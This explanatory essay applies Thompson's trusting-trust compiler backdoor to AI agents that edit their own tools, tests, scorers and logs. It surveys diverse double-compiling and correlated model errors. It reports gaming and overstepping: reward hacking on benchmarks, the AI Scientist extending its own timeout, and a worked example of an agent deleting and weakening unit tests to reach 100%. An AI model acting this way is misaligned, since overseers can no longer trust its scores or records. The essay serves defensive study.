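# The trusting-trust problem when an AI agent writes or modifies its own tools and tests

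## Thompson's compiler backdoor and agents that edit their own tools

The trusting-trust problem is the difficulty of verifying software when the tools that build or check it may be untrustworthy. The name comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the 1984 Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson. Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs, can carry a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source. The backdoor survives even when someone rebuilds the compiler from that source.

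The trusting-trust problem now applies to AI because language models write large amounts of software, including their own tools and the tests used to check their work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) notes that later versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were largely written by Claude Code itself, under human review.

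### Agents, scaffolds, harnesses and scorers

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the task is finished. The code, prompts and tools around the model are called the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. Changing the scaffold therefore changes the agent, even if the model stays the same. A self-modifying agent edits its own scaffold to produce its next version, usually leaving the model unchanged.

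Developers measure an agent's ability with a test harness, the set of programs that run the agent's work, apply tests and time limits, and report a result. The scorer is the part of the harness that turns a run into a score. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project. The agent edits the project's code, the harness runs the project's tests, and the scorer counts a success only if the previously failing tests now pass and the edit has broken no others.

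The harness usually also keeps a transcript of everything the model wrote and every tool it called. Anthropic distinguishes this transcript from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

The scaffold, tests, scorer and transcript are all files or running programs, so an agent that can write files and run programs can change any of them that its permissions allow.

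### A backdoor with no source code

Thompson took the idea from an Air Force document that he could no longer trace. It was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), a study of the Multics operating system. Karger and Schell had considered backdoors, or trap doors, that an intruder patches directly into machine code. Reading the source code doesn't reveal such a patch, but recompiling the system removes it. Karger and Schell recall in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code so that the customer could recompile the system. But they had pointed out in 1974 that this safeguard could fail because the Multics compiler compiled itself. A trap door in the compiler could insert trap doors into the rest of the system and reinsert itself at each recompilation.

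Thompson built such a thing for Unix, and the lecture explains it in three stages. It starts with a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible at first, since a program that contains its own text would seem to need a copy of the copy, and so on without end. The way out is to store the text once and use it twice:

```
text = "(the two lines below)"
print the line that defines text, with text filled in
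print text
```

The first print instruction reproduces the top line, and the second reproduces everything after it. Thompson's version, in the programming language C, stores the text as a long list of character codes. Another program can easily write a self-reproducing program like this, and the self-reproducing program can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest. Both properties matter for what follows. At this stage, an inspector can find everything by reading the source, although the list of numbers takes some decoding.

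The next stage concerns the compiler, and nothing in it is malicious. The C compiler is itself a C program, so each new version passes through the previous one. Programmers write characters that have no printed form as a backslash and a letter, for example `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to turn the pair into the number that the machine uses. The source of the compiler does this with a circular definition. It says, in effect, that `\n` means `\n`, and this works because the existing binary (the compiler in its machine-code form) already contains the number. Suppose a programmer now wants to add `\v`, the vertical tab. The existing binary has no number for `\v` and rejects the circular version, so the programmer looks up the code, which is 11, and proceeds in two steps:

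```
step 1:  if the input is '\' then 'v', return 11      (compile and install)
step 2:  if the input is '\' then 'v', return '\v'    (compile again)
```

After the second step, the number 11 is gone from the source but remains in the binary, and each compiler binary includes it in the next one it compiles. Thompson compared this to learning. Someone inspecting the source would find a harmless line of code but couldn't tell what number `\v` stands for, because the source no longer fully describes the compiler.

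In the last stage a backdoor takes the place of the number 11. The target is `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords:

```
compile(source):
    if source contains login's password check:
        add "or the password is the secret one", then translate
    else if source contains the compiler's own code:
        add both of these rules, then translate
    else:
        translate
```

With the first rule alone, anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would notice the trick. The second rule adds both rules to any new compiler that the old one compiles, so the attacker can remove them from the source. The old compiler needs the text of the rules to do this, and the self-printing program from the first stage supplies it. In Thompson's procedure, the attacker compiles the source with both rules once using a clean compiler, installs the result as the official compiler, and then deletes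 the rules from the source.

| Moment | Compiler source | Compiler binary in use | `login` built with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | clean | clean | clean |
| Attacker edits the source | both rules visible | clean | clean |
| Attacker compiles and installs it | both rules visible | backdoored | backdoored |
| Attacker restores the source | clean | backdoored | backdoored |
| Someone rebuilds from clean source | clean | backdoored | backdoored |

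A person who reads only the source cannot tell the first row from the last.

Thompson kept the code, and forty years later the programmer Russ Cox asked for it and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix, as he describes in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. It searches for particular lines of text in the source of `login` and of the compiler, and inserts more text after them. Cox installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt both programs from clean source, and logged in to the administrator's account with the secret password. The backdoored compiler was larger than the clean one, at 12,918 bytes instead of 10,724, but the difference helps only someone who already knows what size to expect.

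The compiler's size also exposed Thompson's original backdoor. Thompson had arranged for another Unix group, PWB, to copy the compiler. According to Cox's reconstruction, the group noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself, because a bug in the attack added a stray zero byte to a stored string. They eventually got back to a clean compiler. Cox also wrote a present-day version of the attack for the Go compiler. As with the original, the source tree was clean, but the rebuilt compiler still altered the programs it compiled.

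### What an inspection can certify

Compilers are the best-known target, but Thompson remarked that any program that handles other programs would have worked, and that lower-level backdoors are harder to find. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) carried out a complete attack through an ordinary build utility that never reads source code. One tampered copy of the utility was enough to spread the backdoor through a Linux distribution that they built from unmodified source.

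In general, inspecting an artifact is only as reliable as the tools used to build and inspect it. Someone who carefully reads the compiler's source can verify the source, but to conclude anything about the binary, they must also assume that the source was translated faithfully. Reading the source provides no evidence for that assumption.

Tools used to inspect software deserve as much suspicion as those used to build it. Thompson's code did nothing when a user ran the compiler with the option that prints its intermediate text, so anyone checking for the backdoor that way would have seen clean output. Karger and Schell had likewise proposed that their compiler trap door leave the inserted code out of the compiler's own listing. During their work on Multics, they also erased the file-modification dates that would have shown what they had changed. Another of their trap doors, deliberately harmless,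 reached a computer at the Pentagon through Honeywell's normal distribution. Nobody found it until roughly a year after their report came out, when it returned an odd error during an audit at General Motors.

If people had to check every tool with another tool, the checking would never end. In practice they stop at a trust anchor. For AI agents, this means something that the agent cannot change, that people assume is correct, and that other checks depend on. When a compiler is suspect, a second compiler from an independent source can serve as the trust anchor, and David Wheeler's countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, relies on one. Preventing the agent from changing a trust anchor does not make the anchor correct, since tests on a disk that the agent cannot write to may still test the wrong thing.

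### Four things an agent may edit

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a function that reads dates from invoices, and everything involved is in one folder that the agent can write to. The agent can then edit the function, its own tools, the tests and scorer, and its records.

The date function is the product, which the agent is supposed to edit. Editing it removes whatever trust the old code had earned through years of use or its author's reputation. Tests and code review exist to replace that trust, so a user whose agent edits only the product is in much the same position as someone who has hired a new programmer.

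An agent's tools include the scripts it uses to search files and run commands, and the standing instructions in its scaffold. If the agent changes the test script to skip slow tests, the message "all tests passed" no longer covers those tests, in this task or in any later task that uses the script. It is then no longer safe to trust that a command does what its name says. This is the closest parallel to Thompson's compiler, because a tool outlives the task for which the agent made it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that write tools and save them for reuse. Even with leading models of the time, the agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases. When the researchers offered the agents appealing external tools that contained malicious code, the agents failed to reject them nearly 93% of the time.

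A self-authored test is one that the agent wrote or edited and that judges the agent's own work. If the agent takes 03/04 to mean the fourth of March and the invoices come from Britain, the function and its test will contain the same mistake, and the pass shows only that the two agree. Editing the scorer goes further, since the number may then no longer depend on the function at all:

```
before:  score = tests passed / all tests
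after:   score = tests passed / tests that ran without crashing
```

This edit can raise the score without any change to the date function. An honest engineer might also make it for a decent reason, such as an unreliable test machine. Once an agent can edit the scorer, a higher score can come from better work or from a different measurement, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Finally, the agent may edit the records of what it did, such as logs, transcripts and summaries. Reviewers then can't use them to find out whether it changed anything else. A log remains useful as evidence if the harness writes it somewhere the agent can't reach, but a log in the shared folder is no more trustworthy than the agent's other output.

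The damage grows as the agent gains the ability to edit the product, then the tests, the tools, and the records. Users judge the product by the tests, rely on the tools to run the tests, and check the records to see whether the tests or tools have changed. If the agent can edit all four, nothing inside the folder can establish whether the date function works, and the user needs evidence from outside it.

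### Where the comparison with the compiler is loose

Unlike Thompson's backdoor, a harmful edit by an agent may not be intended by the agent or anyone else. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary bug-fixing tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it distilled from them. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a standard test, but it refused only 54.4% when given the saved strategies. No attacker took part, and the model's parameters did not change.

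Optimising for a score is a second route to the same kind of result. Reduced to its core, a self-improving system runs a loop like this:

```
repeat:
    propose a change to the agent
    run the changed agent and compute its score
    keep the change if the score went up
```

The loop keeps any change that raises the score, including one that exploits a gap in the tests or alters the scorer. Getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and it is common. The US standards agency NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. NIST counts behaviour as cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule, and does not try to work out what the model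 understood. This is sensible for judging whether a score is valid, because the score is wrong whether or not the model meant to cheat. Intent matters more when choosing a defence, because only a model that cheats deliberately could adapt its behaviour to get past an audit.

Thompson's backdoor was also deterministic. Compiling the same source with the same compiler produces the same binary, apart from small differences such as an embedded file name, so one can compare two binaries byte by byte. Agents, however, vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be clean. Attackers face the same uncertainty. When Roesner and Kohno adapted Thompson's attack to self-modifying agents, they found that its success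 depended on factors outside the attacker's control, unlike Thompson's "deterministic and straightforward Trojan".

An agent's edits are harder to hide than a patched binary because most are in plain text, where comparing the old and new files will show them. But this helps little if nobody reads the comparison. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

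A bad edit by an agent is in one respect harder to eliminate than Thompson's compiler backdoor. The backdoor needed self-reproducing code to persist, and as Malka and colleagues point out, a large enough change to the compiler's source could stop the malicious binary from recognising it and so from inserting the backdoor into the next compiler. An agent's edit can return without such code, because the conditions that produced it remain if a reviewer deletes the edit but leaves the same model working towards the same score.

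### Trusting the author when the author is a model

Thompson drew two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. The better-known one is that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow this, since even a programmer who writes every line still depends on a compiler and a processor. The workable conclusion opens the lecture: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." Cox observes that this is roughly what has happened. Programmers download and run strangers' code with hardly any checking, and for the most part nothing bad happens.

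Trust in people, however, also has support outside the code. Programmers have reputations and employers, and they are subject to the law. Thompson ended his lecture by discussing criminal penalties and the need for a social stigma against breaking into computers. A model can have a track record, but it faces no penalties, and a record earned in one scaffold may not carry over to another. Developers also train a model rather than write it as Thompson wrote a compiler, and no person has read all of the training data. In remarks quoted in Herb Sutter's *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that attackers can poison training data and exploit the result years later, and that further training does not remove the compromise. He calls this Thompson's attack "all over again". The parallel fits the model better than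 it fits the agent's files, because the model, like the compiler binary, is opaque and everything passes through it.

One answer is to make a person take the author's role. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify their right to submit code. A human has to review everything the AI generated, sign for it and take full responsibility. This preserves Thompson's conclusion by counting the reviewer as the author, and it keeps someone answerable. But it can't ensure that the reviewer understands the code, and the value of the signature depends on careful reading, which has become scarce.

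Developers are filling the gap with more AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic credits that code to its engineers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude catches mistakes in code it wrote. When the same model writes and reviews code, the review may have the same weakness as a test the model writes for its own code. Anthropic acknowledges that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Roesner and Kohno expect that the root of trust in many self-modifying systems will no longer be human.

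People who use an agent's code therefore cannot rely on trust in its author as much as Thompson did, and have to rely more on evidence that does not depend on who wrote the code. The Linux kernel documentation also has a rule that calls for such evidence. An AI assistant that reports a non-trivial bug has to try to build a reproducer, a program or procedure that triggers the bug, to check that the bug is real. A maintainer can read the reproducer and run it on a machine that the assistant has never had access to.

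## Checking one compiler with another: diverse double-compiling

A maintainer who runs an AI assistant's reproducer on a clean machine still relies on the compiler installed there. If that compiler carries Thompson's backdoor, recompiling it from source does not remove the backdoor, and the binary is too large for anyone to realistically compare with its source by hand. Diverse double-compiling is a practical way to check for the backdoor. The programmer Henry Spencer outlined the idea in 1998, and David A. Wheeler worked out its assumptions and first demonstrated it publicly in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005).

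### Compiling the same source twice

The tester needs the suspect compiler's binary, A, the source code that supposedly corresponds to it, sA, and a second compiler, T, from somewhere else. Wheeler writes c(s, X) for the binary that results when compiler X compiles source s. There are three compilations:

```
regeneration check:      c(sA, A)      compare with A
stage 1:             B = c(sA, T)
stage 2:             C = c(sA, B)      compare with A
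```

A and T are different programs and normally compile the same source to different machine code. B therefore won't match A, and the method doesn't require it to. But B is compiled from sA, A's source, so it should behave as A does. When B compiles sA, it should produce the same bytes A would, which are the bytes of A itself.

Suppose sA contains a rule that turns the statement `return 0` into the three bytes `31 C0 C3`, and that the compiler uses this statement in its own code. T turns the same statement into six bytes, `B8 00 00 00 00 C3`, which also return zero on an Intel processor.

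| Binary | Compiler that made it | Its own bytes for `return 0` | Bytes it writes for `return 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | an earlier copy of A | `31 C0 C3` | `31 C0 C3` |
| B | T | `B8 00 00 00 00 C3` | `31 C0 C3` |
| C | B | `31 C0 C3` | `31 C0 C3` |

T generated B's bytes, but B follows the rules in sA, so C comes out the same as A. Now suppose that A also contains Thompson's two rules, which are absent from sA. Neither stage 1 nor stage 2 runs A, so the two rules are not copied into C. A and C then differ, and the comparison fails.

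A backdoored compiler would still pass the regeneration check, because it inserts the backdoor into its own copy. The check is a control. If A can't reproduce itself, perhaps because it writes the time of day into its output, a mismatch in stage 2 isn't evidence of a backdoor. Developers of many compilers, including the GNU project's GCC, already run a similar self-compilation test to find bugs, but Wheeler notes in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), that a corrupted compiler can pass that test too.

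### What a match proves, and on what premises

A match proves that A corresponds to sA, so a person can learn what the binary does by reading the source. Someone still has to read it, because a match doesn't prove that the source is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2016 discovery that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not typically detect that.

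The proof assumes that the tester has the right source and uses the same build options that produced A. The suspect compiler must be deterministic, although T need not be. T must also interpret the programming language in the way sA requires. T, the machines and the comparison program must not contain a backdoor that affects this test in the same way as the one in A. T can be slow, or even malicious towards other programs, without invalidating the result.

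The last premise is the hardest to establish. Without a formal proof that T is correct, a tester can only make a shared backdoor unlikely. One way is to choose a compiler by unrelated authors that A never compiled at any point in its history. Choosing an old compiler also helps, since its authors could hardly have planted code to recognise a program that did not yet exist. Running the test on a different processor and operating system helps against backdoors outside the compiler. The defender has an advantage because the attacker must act first, without knowing which compiler will serve as T. The defender can even write T from scratch, since it only has to compile one program. Wheeler likens the resulting evidence to a legal proof, and further tests with other compilers can strengthen that evidence.

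A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. In his 2005 demonstration, Wheeler took tcc, a small C compiler, as the suspect and gcc as T. The files differed at first, and after much work he traced this to two innocent causes. One was a bug, already on tcc's to-do list, in how tcc handled certain small numbers. Because of it, a tcc built by tcc wrote some instructions in six bytes, while a tcc built by gcc wrote equivalent ones in three. The other was that tcc stored a ten-byte number in a twelve-byte space without setting the last two bytes, which kept whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler patched both, the two routes gave identical files.

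That test involved no real backdoor, and it covered only compilers that compile themselves. The 2009 dissertation addresses both limitations. If a different "parent" compiler built A, the tester compiles the parent's source with T in stage 1 and uses the result to compile sA in stage 2. Wheeler formally proved the method and applied it to four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC. The method detected the corrupted compiler. The success with GCC matters because a method that worked only on toy compilers would protect very little software.

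### Reproducible builds and a 357-byte seed

Bitwise comparison depends on reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Reproducible builds can reveal tampering even without a second compiler. In the SolarWinds attack, malware on the company's build system inserted a backdoor that was absent from the product's source. Wheeler recommends independent rebuilding as a defence, because a build on an untampered machine would have produced a different file. But if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all reproduce the same corrupted program, and the matching files will wrongly suggest that it is safe.

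A related practice, bootstrapping, deals with where the compiler came from. Each compiler binary is built with an earlier one, and a Linux distribution normally starts this chain from ready-made binaries. For the distribution Guix, these once totaled about 250 MB, which *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) describes as next to impossible to inspect.

Guix has since replaced the compilers in that set with a program of 357 bytes. The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes each pair as one byte. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* shows what its source looks like:

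```
58    # POP_EAX    ; Get the number of arguments
```

Only the `58` ends up in the program, as a single byte, and the rest explains what that byte does. Since each pair of digits corresponds to one byte of the binary, a patient person could check the whole seed against the processor's manual. The Guix manual gives this equivalence as the reason for counting the binary as source.

From there each tool builds a slightly more capable one. After several steps, hex0 leads to M2-Planet, which can compile simple C. M2-Planet builds Mes, which contains a more complete C compiler. Mes then builds a version of tcc, the compiler Wheeler had tested, and tcc leads to GCC. More than 22,000 packages depend on this chain.

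Guix users still have to trust more than the seed. When Guix announced the new bootstrap, a prebuilt 25 MiB program still directed the builds, and everything ran on an existing Linux kernel. A reader can check the 357-byte seed in an afternoon, but someone also has to review the source of every later tool in the chain, because any of it could contain a backdoor.

The two approaches can support each other. Developers rebuilt the Mes compiler on three distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of GCC, and got the same file every time. Wheeler knows of no earlier public use of diverse double-compiling by anyone but himself. But he considers the evidence limited because the three systems shared many components and all used some version of GCC.

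| Practice | What a successful check establishes | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | The binary corresponds to its source | That T lacks the same backdoor; the test machines; whoever read the source |
| Reproducible builds | Separate builders got the same file | The compiler and tools they had in common; whoever read the source |
| Building from a small seed | The compilers come from readable source | Whoever read the seed and each later source; the program directing the builds; the kernel |

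A tester can remove the kernel from this list by treating all the software on a machine as A and rebuilding it on a different system. Hardware is more difficult because there is no simple way to check that two chips are identical. Wheeler cites a sabotaged processor that University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016, in which the malicious addition could be as small as one logic gate.

### Rebuilding what an agent made

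These checks also work for many of the tools that agents write. Suppose the agent repairing the invoice-date function also writes a fast date parser in C and leaves both the source and the compiled program in the shared folder. A reviewer can copy the source to a machine the agent can't reach, build it there and compare the result with the agent's compiled program. This works even though the agent would write a different parser if asked again, because the agent takes no part in the rebuild. If the agent had written a compiler, the reviewer could apply the full method with T.

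Diverse double-compiling helps less with scripts, which make up much of an agent's scaffold, because a script has no separate binary that could differ from its source. The reviewer still has to trust the interpreter and know what the script does. Rebuilding would not expose a test script that skips the slow tests, because every rebuild would reproduce it.

In what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, the self-perpetuating code appears in only one released version of a compiler's source, so someone who compares only the first and last versions misses it. An agent could do the same by changing a build script, using it to make a new tool, and then restoring the script. Wheeler advises repeating the test on every release, or at least periodically. For an agent that rebuilds its tools many times a day, this is feasible only if the checking is automatic and runs outside the agent's control.

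A reviewer might also want to check the agent itself by giving the same task to another model and comparing the results. Bitwise comparison fails here, partly because models vary from run to run and partly because the task is loosely specified. In diverse double-compiling, B behaves like A because sA specifies exactly what the compiler must do. A request such as "Write a function that reads invoice dates" leaves most decisions open, so two good answers need not match.

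The remaining option is to compare behaviour. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always do the same thing, but the reviewer can run both on the same inputs and see whether the outputs agree. This can reveal ordinary bugs, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor that responds to a single password. Wheeler similarly thinks that a project that compares compilers on random test programs is extremely unlikely to find a Trojan horse of Thompson's kind. Even for ordinary bugs, agreement is good evidence only if the two programs are unlikely to have the same bugs.

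### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Engineers relied on that assumption long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Twenty-three programs were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of them never failed.

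If program i fails with probability pᵢ and all failures are independent, then on any one test:

```
P0    = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) ... (1 − p27)         no program fails
P1    = sum over all i of  pi × P0 / (1 − pi)  exactly one fails
Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1                            two or more fail
```

If the students' programs failed independently at their actual rates, at least two would fail on about 127 tests in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such tests, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

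The students had made some of the same errors. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Roughly half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't be the cause. Knight and Leveson thought it more likely that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

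Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating its methods and findings. The original conclusion was limited to one small program. It implied that calculations can overstate the reliability of voting if they assume that versions fail independently, but not that voting is useless.

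Wheeler argues in his dissertation that this result does not invalidate diverse double-compiling. The method's premises support him, because it compares two binaries of one program, not two independently written programs. For a backdoor to escape detection, T would have to insert the same malicious code into that program. Two programmers won't write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident, even though they can easily both forget about 180 degrees.

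### Do different models make different mistakes?

A reviewer can easily get a second program from another model, but comparing the two programs is the N-version programming that Knight and Leveson tested, not Wheeler's diverse double-compiling. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no errors in the million tests that followed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

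Agents from different vendors often made the same errors. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle.

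Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting. Across every possible group of three programs, a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This average overstates the benefit, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original total, and any two better programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Within each of the three languages, programs also failed together on 419 inputs, which suggests that they shared errors voting couldn't remove.

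*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test, in which twelve models, mostly small or older, wrote programs for 224 problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure was 72% for edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a reviewer most needs a second opinion. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, so asking a model to check its work "in a fresh way" is a weak substitute for using another model.

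Language models' errors are also correlated on tasks other than coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the corresponding figure was 87%. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on that legal test, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

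It is less clear whether the problem gets worse as models improve. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether two programs failed the same tests, whatever the wrong output was, and found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. Mistakes in an answer key would also make the best models seem to err alike. Neither result settles how the strongest coding agents of late 2026 would compare.

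Shared errors also make one model's reviews of another's work less accurate. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. The researchers recommend calibrating each grading model against questions with known answers.

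Choosing a model from another company is sensible, but the two models may still share an origin. Wheeler's ideal is a T built without using A at any stage. Outsiders can rarely confirm that kind of independence for language models, because developers seldom disclose all their training data. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

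A second model is therefore most useful when it disagrees with the first. If two models read 03/04 on an invoice differently, at least one is wrong for that invoice, and the reviewer learns that the instructions were ambiguous. If both put the month first, they may just share a bias toward the American date format. An old invoice whose date the company already knows would be better evidence than a third model's output.

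## A timeout and unit tests inside files the agent may edit

An old invoice with a known date becomes a test once someone writes down the right answer and has a program compare it with the function's output. If the agent can write to the test's folder, it can change that answer too. A much-discussed case from August 2024 raised the same problem with a time limit, which is simpler than a test.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

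The AI Scientist is a system that automates machine-learning research. The Japanese company Sakana AI built it with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It starts from a template, a small working program written by a person. A language model proposes an idea, and a coding tool named Aider edits the template's experiment file to try it. The system then runs the file, plots the results and writes a paper, for about $15. If a run fails or takes too long, the system sends the error message back to Aider for a fix, up to four times.

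When Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, it described some of the system's odd behaviour under the heading "Bloopers". In one case, the experiments hit the time limit and the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period" instead of making the code faster. In another, it added a command that made the experiment restart itself, and the copies multiplied until someone intervened. The accompanying paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), acknowledges "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated the system's code from the rest of the computer. It recommends running the system in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage.

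The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), took the edits as a sign of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as computing time. He called the case a harmless toy example that foreshadowed real problems.

### Which file held the limit

The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where the user nostalgebraist compared Sakana's screenshots with the code the company had released. That code keeps the experiment file, which Aider edits, separate from the runner, which calls Aider and executes the experiment. The time limit is in the runner, and as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Aider can't change it there. But the screenshot shows an edit to the experiment file. The edited line uses a variable that the released templates use to time their experiments, so an earlier template probably had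 a time limit of its own. In outline, the two arrangements are:

```
limit in the experiment file:
    start = current time
    after each training step:
        if current time - start > 2 hours: stop

limit in the runner:
    start the experiment as a separate program
    if it is still running after 2 hours: kill it
```

If this reconstruction is right, Sakana's phrase "its own execution script" is misleading, because the system edited the file it was supposed to edit. The released prompts and code comments also contain no instruction to leave the limit alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the system in depth, making a similar point. Aider shows a model an error and asks for a fix, and removing the limit is an obvious fix for a timeout.

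The surviving evidence can't settle the dispute. The screenshots match nothing in the published experiment logs, and none of the released templates contains the limit. The missing template may or may not have had a comment saying that the limit was fixed. A later account doesn't help much. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes whose authors include two of the system's creators, reports that the edit raised the limit from two hours to four. It quotes the team as saying that the code ran "within a controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the original paper, and it still describes the edited file as an execution script.

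Moving the limit to the runner was the right change, because the clock keeps running however Aider edits the experiment. But the protection is incomplete without a sandbox, since an experiment that runs under the same user account as the runner could rewrite the runner's file before the next run. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, still reports minimal direct sandboxing, though it strongly recommends strict sandboxing and adds limits on processes to the earlier list of precautions.

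The model's motive matters for deciding how far to trust it, but whatever the motive, the time limit was not evidence of how long a run took. Suppose the system reports in a paper that a new method beats the standard one when each trains for up to two hours. If the new method actually had four, the comparison is unfair, yet the experiment's log can accurately record that the run finished within the edited limit. To know how long the run took, a reader needs start and end times from a clock that the experiment can't change.

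Another LessWrong commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a timeout, or changes what a test checks, because the goal seems to be a green checkmark instead of correct code. Coding agents routinely have the chance to do the same, because most software projects keep their tests next to the code.

### Twenty tests, one deleted and one weakened

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. The line that does the checking is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Suppose the invoice-date function has 20 unit tests, and the agent's version passes 18. One test fails because the function accepts 31 February as a date. The other fails because the function reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, although the invoices are British. The agent deletes the February test and edits the other:

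```
before:  assert read_date("03/04/2026") == 3 April 2026
after:   assert read_date("03/04/2026") is a date
```

The score rises to 100%, although the function is exactly as wrong as before:

```
original tests:             18 of 20 pass     90.0%
after deleting one test:    18 of 19 pass     94.7%
after weakening another:    19 of 19 pass    100.0%
```

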